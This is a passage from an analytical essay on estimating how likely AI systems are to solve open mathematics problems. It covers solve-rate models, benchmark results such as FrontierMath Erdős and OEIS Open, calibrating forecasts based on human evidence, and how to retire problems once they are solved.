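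The average solve rate is a/(a + b). When a is small, many problems have rates close to zero. After n failures on a problem, the distribution for its rate is again a beta distribution, with b + n in place of b, so the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

a/(a + b + n).

This is the counterpart, for separate attempts, of the gamma model for years. The chance that a problem is still unsolved after k attempts comes from multiplying the chances of failure:

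U(k) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues choose the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Their method works even if some problems have had more attempts than others. For Astra's record of about three attempts at each of the 56 conjectures and one at each of the remaining seven, it gives roughly a = 0.02 and b = 0.4. The table compares this model with one in which every problem has the beta distribution's average solve rate, 4.8%.

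| Attempts per problem | Share solved, equal rates | Share solved, beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 13% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 17% |

If every problem has the same solve rate, repeated attempts solve nearly all of them. In the beta model, early attempts solve the few easy problems, and the rest have solve rates so low that ten times as many attempts add only about four percentage points. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that this slow improvement depends on how many problems have solve rates near zero. For any one problem, the chance of still having no solution after k attempts falls exponentially with k. Averaged over a beta distribution of solve rates, it falls only in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 0.02, doubling the number of attempts reduces the unsolved share by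 1.4%.

The forecast for 1,000 attempts is very uncertain. The values a = 0.05 and b = 0.8 fit Astra's record almost as well, and they give a forecast of 32% of the problems solved instead of 17%. Five solved problems are too few to choose between these forecasts. Kazdan and colleagues recommend giving most of the extra attempts to the hardest problems, because distinguishing a solve rate of 25% from one of 75% adds almost nothing to a forecast for many attempts. By that standard, the later attempts at problem 74 gave Epoch AI a lot of information about that problem but very little about the hardest ones.

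The model also treats attempts as interchangeable, but Astra's were not. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so repeated attempts limited to $300 each might never have found one. An elevenfold increase in total spending, from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to more than $220,000, produced three more solutions and raised the solve rate by 4.4 percentage points. On the easier integer-sequence conjectures in *OEIS Open*, a tenfold increase in the spending limit raised the solve rate by about ten percentage points.

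### Measured gains from more attempts

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes a more systematic experiment with 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 of the original FrontierMath problems, which have known answers.

| Runs | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
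| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Under the beta model with small a and b, GPT-5 would solve a nearly constant fraction of the remaining problems at each doubling. It actually solved about 8% of them at the first doubling and 2.5% at the last. Either fewer problems had very low solve rates than a beta distribution would suggest, or GPT-5 had no chance of solving some problems.

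Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times, but it solved none. After 132 failures on each problem, the upper limit on the solve rate for any one of them is 2.2%, so GPT-5 might still solve some eventually. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem with a 50% chance of success at each step. Its solve rate is 1/1,024, and a model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. No finite number of failures can prove that a solve rate is zero. For the same reason, Ye gives only a lower limit for the share of problems that a model could ever solve.

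Epoch AI extrapolated from the shrinking gains and guessed that GPT-5 would never exceed 50% and that all the models of the time together would stay below 70%. Such a ceiling is a poor guide to how later models will do. As of October 2025, AI models had between them solved nine of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved four that no earlier model had solved. By September 2026, Astra had scored 98% on a revised version of the tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

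### Problems that no solver has solved

Item-response theory compares many solvers instead of many attempts by one solver. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability θ and each problem a difficulty d on the same scale. The chance of success is

1/(1 + e^(d − θ)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. If every solver fails, the probability of that result is the product of their chances of failure. Raising d always increases this product, which approaches 100% but never reaches it. No finite difficulty fits best, because a higher one always fits slightly better.

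Programs set aside problems that no one has solved. Winsteps' *Extreme scores*, from the manual of a widely used Rasch program, explains that the program drops problems that nobody or everybody solved, then drops solvers who failed or solved all the remaining ones, and so on. This would remove the entire benchmark run of FrontierMath Erdős. The program would first drop the 66 conjectures that no model solved. On the remaining two, Astra has a perfect score and the other four models have zero, so it would then drop all five models.

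An analyst who wants a finite difficulty estimate has to add information. The table shows several ways to do this for a problem that five equally able models have each failed once. Difficulty is measured relative to the models' common ability.

| Added assumption | Difficulty | Implied solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count zero successes as 0.3 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Count zero successes as 0.5 | 2.2 | 10% |
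| Add one invented success and one invented failure | 1.8 | 14% |
| Normal prior, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.2 | 24% |
| Normal prior, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 2.7 | 6% |

Winsteps' *EXTRSCORE* setting defaults to 0.3, and an earlier program used 0.5. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* describes the method of adding invented results. The five models' failures are the same in every row, so the fourfold range of solve rates comes entirely from the analyst's choice.

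More solvers reduce the influence of the prior. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used results from 1,000 AI models on each question, enough for the data to outweigh the prior. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running one model repeatedly reduces the noise in that model's results but does not add independent respondents. The five models in FrontierMath Erdős come from only two companies, so they may count for fewer than five independent respondents.

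The same sensitivity affects estimates from a single solver's record. Laplace's rule, which corresponds to a = b = 1, gives a 20% chance of success after three failures. The values fitted to Astra's record, a = 0.02 and b = 0.4, give 0.6%. The second figure is more credible for a FrontierMath Erdős conjecture because it reflects Astra's results on the others. But it is the same for every conjecture that Astra failed three times, so ranking those conjectures by difficulty requires evidence specific to each one, such as an expert's forecast or a partial result.

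### Problems that fall together

All these intervals assume that solving one problem does not change the chance of solving another. Seven of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom say that a single new insight might answer all seven, although they would find that surprising. If the seven were independent, one failure on each would put their common solve rate below 35%. If solving one always meant solving them all, the seven failures would count as one and the upper limit would be 95%.

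The effect on the whole benchmark is smaller. If the seven conjectures were always either all solved or all left unsolved, and the others were independent, the number of solutions would be as uncertain as with 42 independent conjectures instead of 68, and a confidence interval would be about 27% wider. The three conjectures about colouring the plane are logically linked. A proof that the answer is 6 would also disprove 5 and 7, so one proof would add three to the score.

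### Failures that nobody reports

For most AI results on open problems, none of these calculations is possible. Tao writes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help are often not disclosed. A company that announces 20 solutions may have tried 25 problems or 2,000, which would make its solve rate 80% or 1%.

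Leaving out failures distorts costs even more. Astra's 14 successful attempts on FrontierMath Erdős cost an average of $326 each, and their total of $4,566 was about 2% of the $220,000 Epoch AI spent. Dividing the full $220,000 by the five problems solved gives $44,000 per problem, 135 times the average cost of a successful attempt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that AI companies' solutions to open problems cost $110 each on average, excluding outliers such as the Navier–Stokes problem at $2.7 million. Binder had usable data for only nine problems, all solved, so his average doesn't show what it would cost to solve a problem chosen in advance.

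An outsider can recover part of the missing information by choosing a list of problems independently of the companies' announcements. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were solved in the six months to December 2026, compared with about one a year between 1975 and 2025. His list includes the problems that remain open, so the count does not depend on which successes the companies chose to publicise. It measures how fast the whole field, including all its AI systems, is solving famous problems. It does not measure any one system's solve rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts the 32 solutions took.

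## Correct human-based estimates before applying them to machines

People had failed for years, often decades, to solve the 32 famous problems on Binder's list that were eventually solved. A problem's age, the past effort spent on it, the prizes offered for it and expert opinion about it all reflect how people have fared with it. Anyone who uses these measures to forecast an AI system's chances should first check how well they predict which problems AI systems solve.

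### Conjectures that few people had tried

*OEIS Open* is a good starting point because it reports every failure. Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a volunteer-edited reference work. They prompted Google's Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting but not famous, and a Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped for technical reasons, and Adamczewski tested general-purpose models on the other 492.

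Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them.

With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Adamczewski then raised the limit to $200 for a random subset of 100 conjectures. On that subset, Flash resolved 29% and Claude Fable 5, which he ran only there, resolved 44%. If the rate rises ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, a fourfold increase should add about six points, and Flash gained seven. Adamczewski saw no clear plateau, and he expects the best models to resolve about 216 of the 492 conjectures with a limit of $200 per conjecture.

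Opus 4.8's solutions cost $10 each on average. If all 345 of its failures used the full $50, the cost per solution, including failures, was about $127. The comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, on FrontierMath Erdős was $10,000.

Three models attempted both sets, so we can compare their results directly.

| Model | OEIS Open | FrontierMath Erdős, $300 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% of 100, $200 limit | 0 of 68 |
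| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% of 100, $200 limit | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% of 492, $50 limit | 0 of 68 |

Bloom had picked the 68 problems because they seemed difficult, so human judgement predicted the models' results very well at this coarse level. Some of the gap may come from Lean, because conjectures about whole numbers need only elementary definitions.

### Age was a poor guide within the set

Adamczewski also recorded when each conjecture was proposed, and his appendix lists the 100 costliest of the 153 that Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 resolved. The more expensive conjectures on that list tend to be newer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if age measured difficulty for machines. The median year of proposal is 2022 for those that cost at least $30 and 2016 for the 23 cheapest, which cost $3 to $5.

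The type of conjecture seems to matter more. Peter Bala proposed 11 of the 22 conjectures that cost at least $30, including the four most expensive. In ten of those 11, he conjectured that certain terms of a sequence leave the same remainder when divided by a power of a prime.

This comparison covers only resolved conjectures, so it can't show whether old ones were less likely to be resolved. Solve rates by year and by citations, which Adamczewski charts in the same appendix, would be a better test because they include unresolved conjectures. Citations are still an imperfect measure, since a paper that cites a sequence may never mention the conjecture about it.

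The other weakness is that some cheap solutions may be to misstated problems. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) advises scepticism about any conjecture that a model settled for less than $5, because the Lean statement may be wrong.

### Long-studied problems that fell in 2026

AI systems also solved problems that people had studied for generations.

| Problem | Year posed | Age when solved | Answer | What the AI system produced |
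|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 years | False | A construction from algebraic number theory |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 87 years | False | A three-line formula |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 24 years | True | A proof that uses a new kind of code |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 years | True | 17.4 million lines of Lean |

Mathematicians had barely improved on Erdős's construction for the unit-distance problem since 1946, and the best upper bound dated from 1984. Noga Alon says in OpenAI's announcement (2026) that he believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, and that an internal OpenAI model generated the mathematics of the disproof in one shot.

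Erdős had placed his points on a rescaled square grid. As complex numbers, two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. The grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with a sequence of ever larger number systems. These contain so many elements of absolute value 1 that, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, n points can form at least n^(1+δ) unit distances.

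In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, the formula guarantees twice as many unit distances as points only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin later raised δ to 0.014, but experiments with small sets of points were very unlikely to lead anyone to the original construction.

A person, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, according to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026).

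The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, concerns problems in which many constraints must hold at once. Roughly, the conjecture is that even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), writes that she never doubted the conjecture, though many of her colleagues did. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes three other specialists who rushed to publish a milestone result after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof.

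Most of the evidence suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) notes that computers had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the critical line. Experts were wrong mainly about when it would be proved and what machines could do. In July 2026, four months before the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof.

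As Epoch AI observes, AI companies disclose little about such experiments, so the machine time behind these results is mostly unknown.

A forecaster relying on age and failed attempts would have judged all four problems far out of reach. Counting the years without progress would have been no more reliable. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. But the four problems here were chosen because AI solved them, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. P versus NP, which is younger than three of them, is still open.

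### Why human and machine difficulty differ

Neglect probably explains much of the success on OEIS Open, as it does for the obscure Erdős problems. It can also affect a famous problem if nearly everyone works on the same side. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a conjecture is true, and have spent 300 person-years trying to prove it but only ten looking for a counterexample. Suppose also that the log-uniform model of effort applies to each side, with a largest plausible value of 100,000 person-years.

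| Next ten person-years spent on | Chance of success if that side is right | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| A proof | 0.56% | 0.5% |
| A counterexample | 7.5% | 0.75% |

Searching for a counterexample is the better bet, even though the conjecture is probably true. This fits the unit-distance result, and two of Astra's five solutions on FrontierMath Erdős also contradicted what Erdős expected. But AI systems also succeed by proving things. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which many specialists doubted, and found a positive answer to a 2007 question about building quantum operations, when Aaronson and most of his colleagues expected a negative one. A solver that doesn't share a field's expectations can have an advantage in both proving and refuting statements.

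The most natural explanation for the unit-distance disproof is that the model had read widely, since algebraic number theorists already knew the proof's main ingredients. Alon and colleagues quote a line from the model's reasoning: "Number fields deserve a closer look." Publishing such a connection makes nearby problems easier for everyone. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

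In a controlled test of reading, by contrast, Adamczewski gave three models an offline library of mathematics papers, and their scores on the 100-conjecture subset did not improve. This is only weak evidence against breadth, because little had been written about many of the conjectures, and the models had probably learned much of the general mathematics in training.

Patience with long calculations clearly helps on some problems. In one of his conjectures, Sun proposed an upper limit on how many numbers of the form 2^k − k it takes to produce every possible remainder on division by n. The limit fails at n = 550,172, where none of the first 17,135,926 numbers leaves the remainder 63,945. A model found and proved this for $56. But length alone doesn't determine the cost. A model also found a counterexample at position 162,178,349,052,694 in another sequence, and that proof cost only $3 because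 it uses a short argument about repeating remainders.

It also helps if a computer can check each attempt, because a system can then discard its own mistakes. In November Aaronson wrote that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction, while several without them had. But easy checking can't be enough. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks seven series of records for faster or better algorithms, and as of August none showed a clear acceleration, even though most of the records take little more than a timed run to check.

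Models sometimes fail because they don't try. Earlier models, for example, stopped when they recognised a problem as open. Encouragement may help. *Q* quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis, for which a staff member who is not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The quotation isn't accompanied by a comparison run without the encouragement, so its effect is unknown. An evaluator could test whether recognising a problem as open affects a model's performance by giving it the same problems with and without the word "open".

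### Where machines gained less

The algorithm records in *Q* contrast with the famous proofs. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013. Its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia had stood since October 2023. In the contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI systems had made five contributions, a fairly small share of the total progress.

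Progress also varied between areas of mathematics. Just under two of the 100 problems on Ben Green's list, which are mostly in number theory and combinatorics, were solved each year from 2019 to 2025. In 2026, three more full or partial solutions had appeared by August, two of them from AI. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, people had solved 17 and AI none.

*Q* warns that such differences may have little to do with the problems themselves. Machines may have gained little in some fields because people spent far less on AI there. Companies may also be keeping algorithmic improvements secret, and some records are easier to track than others.

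One of the seven series tracks the exponent of matrix multiplication, a number ω such that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps. Six improvements after 2010 lowered the best upper bound on ω by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.3713. In October, an OpenAI proof lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six combined. In August, *Q* had correctly reported no acceleration, but that finding did not predict the October drop.

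The FrontierMath Erdős problems are a similar case. By 29 October, others had solved twelve of the problems that Astra never solved. OpenAI's October release solved many of the benchmark's problems at once, according to the tally for Adamczewski and Bloom's collection.

A problem's difficulty can differ even between AI systems of the same period. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that certain polynomials always have one variable with a large influence on the result. Some specialists built whole research programmes around the conjecture. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being surprised that it was missing from OpenAI's October release. He assumed that OpenAI had tried it, and wondered whether it was so much harder than the problems OpenAI did solve. Within weeks a startup, Physical Superintelligence, had a proof from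 its own research software and an internal Claude model. Either the problem was harder for OpenAI's system than for the startup's, or OpenAI had put little effort into it.

### Easy for people, hard for machines

The opposite error is to assume that a machine capable of research mathematics can do whatever people find simple. Translating the OEIS conjectures into Lean was easier than solving them, but it still produced errors. One conjecture says that a quantity is defined for every positive integer. The Lean version also included zero, and a model disproved that version with n = 0. Another conjecture says that two sequences match after a shift, but the translation defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof took one step and cost $3.

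Readers of the OEIS mailing list found some of these faults soon after Adamczewski announced his results there. Antti Karttunen noticed within hours that one published disproof contained a mix-up between two sequences.

A machine's solve rate for bare proofs will be too optimistic if solving the problem also requires a clear explanation or a well-chosen conjecture. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. Its claims were unclear and its citations often irrelevant. Buzzard told Roytburg that machines were abysmal at asking good mathematical questions.

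A problem's obscurity can mislead forecasters in the same way. At $200 per problem, the best model failed on 56% of a set that people had hardly studied, so a forecaster who assumed that neglected problems are easy for machines would have been wrong about most of that set.

### Recalibrate for each system

A correction factor should come from problems whose outcomes are known, including failures. The forecaster fixes a list of open problems and writes down a chance of success for each, using only human evidence. The forecaster then runs the AI system on the list with a fixed budget and compares the number of problems solved with the forecasts. Each field and type of problem should ideally have its own factor, since one measured on counterexamples may be useless for general proofs.

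Let E be the number of solutions that the human-based forecasts predict for one type, and k the number the system finds. The simplest correction is k/E, but it swings wildly when the counts are small. A steadier version is

c = (k + m)/(E + m),

where m controls how much evidence it takes to move c away from 1. If p is a human-based forecast for a new problem, the corrected chance is

1 − (1 − p)^c.

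This multiplies the hazard by c, so the result cannot exceed 100%. The table uses m = 2 and invented results for 45 problems, each with a human-based forecast of 10%.

| Type of problem | Problems | Predicted solutions | Actual solutions | c | A forecast of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or construction | 15 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.3 | 21% |
| Proof of a general statement | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1.25 | 12% |
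| Better bound or faster algorithm | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 7% |

For counterexamples, the simple ratio would be 4. The smaller factor is safer, especially because one new technique may account for several of the six solutions.

Recently solved problems can supply further data if the forecaster takes them from a list fixed beforehand. Picking them from announcements would leave out the failures and make c far too high. The Decoder reported that when GPT-5.2 was current, a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed success rates of only 1–2%, mostly on easier problems.

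Unlike open problems, problems with unpublished human solutions, such as those in First Proof, have a known human difficulty. If contributors also record how long they took, a forecaster can compare human time with machine cost for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such problems are few and may be too easy for current systems, and that grading them is laborious. In one round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, and the work must be repeated for each new system.

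The factor has to be re-estimated for each generation of models, and a forecaster can't infer how much has changed on one set of problems from results on another. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, built around a model released in February 2026, resolved 9% of the OEIS Open conjectures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, released two and three months later, resolved 26% and 30% at a similar cost per solution and with much simpler software. The next generation, Fable 5 and Sol, scored only a few points higher than those two on the 100-conjecture subset. A forecaster judging by that small gain would not have expected Fable 5 to help refute the Jacobian conjecture.

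Every corrected estimate should state the AI system, its software and budget, the calibration problems and the date. When a new model appears, a quick check is to run it on some of the calibration problems that the old model failed. If it solves several of them, the old correction factor is too low and the whole calibration needs repeating.

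## Plan for problems that can be used only once

Every open problem is a single-use item, meaning that it loses its value as a test once someone publishes a solution. A later model may have seen the solution in training or may find it on the web, so a correct answer no longer shows that the model could have discovered it. Problems that an old model failed to solve are therefore useful for testing a new model only if their solutions are still unpublished.

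Publishing a proof can make related problems much easier. Richard Schwartz of Brown University spent about four years, on and off, proving how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width, a question that had been open for almost 50 years. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on a variant that his published theorem does not cover. Schwartz estimated beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the variant fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might work on it for years. Three of the systems solved it, all by adapting his proof.

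### The easy problems leave first

Organisers can remove each problem once someone solves it, but the remaining problems are then harder on average. Suppose a test has ten open problems, and an old model's solve rates are 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%. A new model solves each problem as often as the old one would in three independent attempts, so if the old model's solve rate is s, the new model's is 1 − (1 − s)³. The table gives each model's expected score as organisers remove the easiest problems.

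| Problems still in the test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 31% | 48% |
| The seven hardest | 11% | 26% |
| The five hardest | 4% | 11% |

If the old model solves the three easiest of ten problems, it scores 30%. The organisers then retire those three and test the new model on the other seven. The new model is better, but it scores 26% on average. A percentage from such a test has no stable meaning, since the old model's expected score would fall from 31% to 4% without any change in the model.

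Comparing both models on the seven remaining problems is fairer, but only if the old model tries them again. Its recorded score on those seven is zero because the organisers would have retired any problem it had solved. On a second try, it would have a 61% chance of solving at least one. An evaluator who compared the new model's score with the recorded zero would therefore probably see progress even if the two models were identical.

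A set of unsolved problems can shrink quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom chose for FrontierMath Erdős in August.

### Epoch AI's retirement rules

Epoch AI wanted its FrontierMath collection of open problems to show what AI had not solved in mathematics as well as what it had. Epoch AI tests leading models on the problems around when each model is released. Each model gets four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output per run.

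Epoch AI retires a problem once a person or an AI system solves it, and doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models. The collection can show that some AI system has solved a problem of a given significance, but Epoch AI accepts that the collection can't be used to rank models by their ability to solve open problems.

A proof that the requested object does not exist also ends a problem's use as a test. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved by AI if an AI system did most of the work on the proof, and removes it if humans did. A forecaster should record both kinds of case, because each impossible problem is evidence about what share of the others may be impossible.

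Some problems ask for an improvement on a record, and Epoch AI counts them as solved as soon as anyone beats the original one. It plans to keep testing models against the new record, but by default not as part of the official collection, because fewer people will have tried to beat the new record and its difficulty is harder to judge. This is reasonable, but it can give all the credit to a small first improvement. For example, Julia Stadlmann's small improvement to the bound on prime gaps would have counted as solving that problem, and the much larger improvement three days later would have received no credit.

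After a problem is solved, there may be a short period when other models can still try it fairly. Epoch AI used this period to test models on the hypergraph problem, which it later dropped as not notable enough. Three models also solved the problem in Epoch AI's own testing software, which is the best reply to a reader's objection that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price might have found the right sequence of prompts to lead GPT-5.4 Pro to its solution. But Epoch AI published a full transcript of the original solution, so a later model with web access can't repeat the test on equal terms.

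### When people and AI solve a problem together

Retiring a problem is simple, but deciding who solved it is not. The table lists some 2026 entries from Epoch AI's change log.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Adds the Hadamard matrix of order 668 |
| 27 June | Stops displaying failed AI attempts |
| 31 July | Expands the collection to 50 problems and removes three others, two of them because of unreliable verifiers |
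| 11 August | Marks the M23 problem as solved by humans |
| 12 August | Provisionally marks the Hadamard problem as solved by AI |
| 16 September | Introduces the label "human + AI" |

One of the six mathematicians who found the M23 polynomial said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Another wrote that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans because, at the time, it credited AI only when the AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas.

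A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. An Anthropic researcher reported one with 668 rows and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI marked this problem as solved by AI, but said it would change the label if the team's later reports showed that people had contributed significantly to the core mathematical ideas.

The September label is for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. Epoch AI applied it to several problems and suggests counting them as solved by AI in any analysis with only two categories. A problem can therefore be reclassified from solved by humans to solved by AI without any new mathematics.

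Relabelling human solutions as AI solutions can change an estimated hazard rate considerably. When people solve a problem, the time AI would have needed is censored. Suppose that in one year AI solves five of 50 problems and people solve another five, on average halfway through the year. The problems have been open for a total of 45 years (40 + 10 × ½), so AI's hazard rate is 5/45, or 11% a year. Relabelling three of the human solutions as AI solutions raises it to 8/45, or 18%. A forecast about AI working alone should keep joint solutions censored.

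### Ways to keep testing

Adamczewski and Bloom suggest using the date when a model's training data ends. An evaluator can leave out every conjecture solved before that date and compare all the models on the rest. This works for FrontierMath Erdős because the models have no internet access and their library of papers stops in 2022. It would fail in a test that allows web search, as Epoch AI's other collection does. For M23, a model could look up the explicit polynomial in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues.

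The drawback of this remedy is that the newest model's training date limits the problem set for every model. In the ten-problem example, the comparison on seven problems is fair, but the new model solves an average of 1.8 of them and the old model 0.8, so one run of each would rarely be enough to tell the two apart. Older models can still try the retired problems offline while their owners keep the models available. Those runs can show how hard the problems were for the old models, but they can't measure progress by new ones.

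Another remedy is to delay publication. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) released ten research questions but kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that people could test AI systems on the questions. Delaying publication of a solution to an open problem would give evaluators time to try other models on it. Epoch AI is well placed to arrange such a delay because anyone who buys access to its verifiers must report a success to Epoch AI and to the mathematician who contributed the problem.

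But a delay leaves other mathematicians working on a problem that someone has already solved, and it can't prevent an independent discovery. Geby Jaff obtained a solution to the hypergraph problem shortly after Barreto and Price did. Testing can also leak the problems. In the first round of First Proof, Abouzaid and colleagues switched off data sharing during their preliminary tests, but Google kept the data for three days and OpenAI kept it for 30.

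Organisers can also replace retired problems with other open problems, of which there are enough to last for some time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before its October release of 372 results. Of those results, 63% were full solutions, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems.

It is hard to find replacements that match the problems they replace. A random draw from the pool doesn't guarantee a match, because the pool is losing its easier problems too. Replacing problems is also expensive if each one needs its own verifier. Epoch AI charges for access to its verifiers partly because every solution uses up a problem that took a lot of work to prepare.

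A forecaster should count a family of related problems as roughly one problem. If one Hadamard matrix is too easy, an evaluator can ask for a larger one, but the same method may produce both. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that the announcement of the matrix of order 668 came with matrices for all the other missing orders up to 2000. Levent Alpöge described the work as a weekend of fun with two colleagues and Claude. If each of those orders had been a separate test problem, that weekend would have used them all up. Once the method is public, asking for a larger matrix tests whether a model can apply the method rather than discover it.

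### Solved but unpublished problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids many of these troubles by using problems that people have solved but not published. For the second round, the organisers chose ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help during the runs, and received 39 submissions. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymised proofs, two or three per submission. Abouzaid and colleagues report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning a proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

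Each problem's authors had to describe its difficulty before the test, so their estimates can be compared with the results. Larry Guth of MIT had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks, or roughly three full days, on a geometry problem. No AI system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks for a problem about an equation with random noise, and one system solved it by a new method that impressed the referees. Ranking these two problems by the time people spent on them would therefore have put them in the wrong order of difficulty for the AI systems.

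Distance from published work may matter more. *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, as saying that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder. She thought their subjects and methods were further from those in the literature. Schwartz's problem fits this view, since the systems could adapt a proof that had once taken years to find. It also shows that keeping a solution unpublished doesn't rule out contamination if a closely related one is in print.

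Computing for the four systems cost roughly $9,100, but the work of the contributors and referees was the scarcer resource. In describing the first round, Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few suitable questions a year. Secrecy also limits how well organisers can screen the problems. For the second round, they screened them only with models whose providers would retain no data, which excluded GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the systems to be tested.

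The limit on proof length also rules out many of the hardest problems. It rose from about five pages in the first round to eight in the second, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) allowed 12. Even so, each of the ten problems in the third round was solved by at least one AI system. Each set can be used only once, because the organisers publish the problems and solutions after grading. First Proof plans a new round for January 2027.

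Using new problems in each round makes it hard to measure improvement. According to First Proof, the best system solved nine problems in October, two more than in June. If both rounds were equally hard and the system had not improved, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 58% of the time. The scoring also differed, since the third round gave negative marks for wrong answers. To check whether difficulty has changed, testers can run an old model on each new set alongside the new models. If the old model's score stays level, the two sets are probably similar in difficulty. GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt at all ten problems in June cost only $117, although referees would still have to grade the old model's proofs.

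### What to record when a problem is solved

A retired problem can still help people estimate the difficulty of other problems if someone records how it was solved. The table uses Erdős problem 571, from FrontierMath Erdős, as an example.

| What to record | Entry for problem 571 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, working alone | Difficulty depends on the solver |
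| Budget | $617 and 41 hours | Places the success on the solve curve |
| Number of attempts | Three, one of them successful | Gives a rough solve rate |
| Prior failures by others | One each by four other models, with a $300 limit | Allows a comparison between solvers |
| Repeat success | None in the three attempts | Shows whether the success was lucky |

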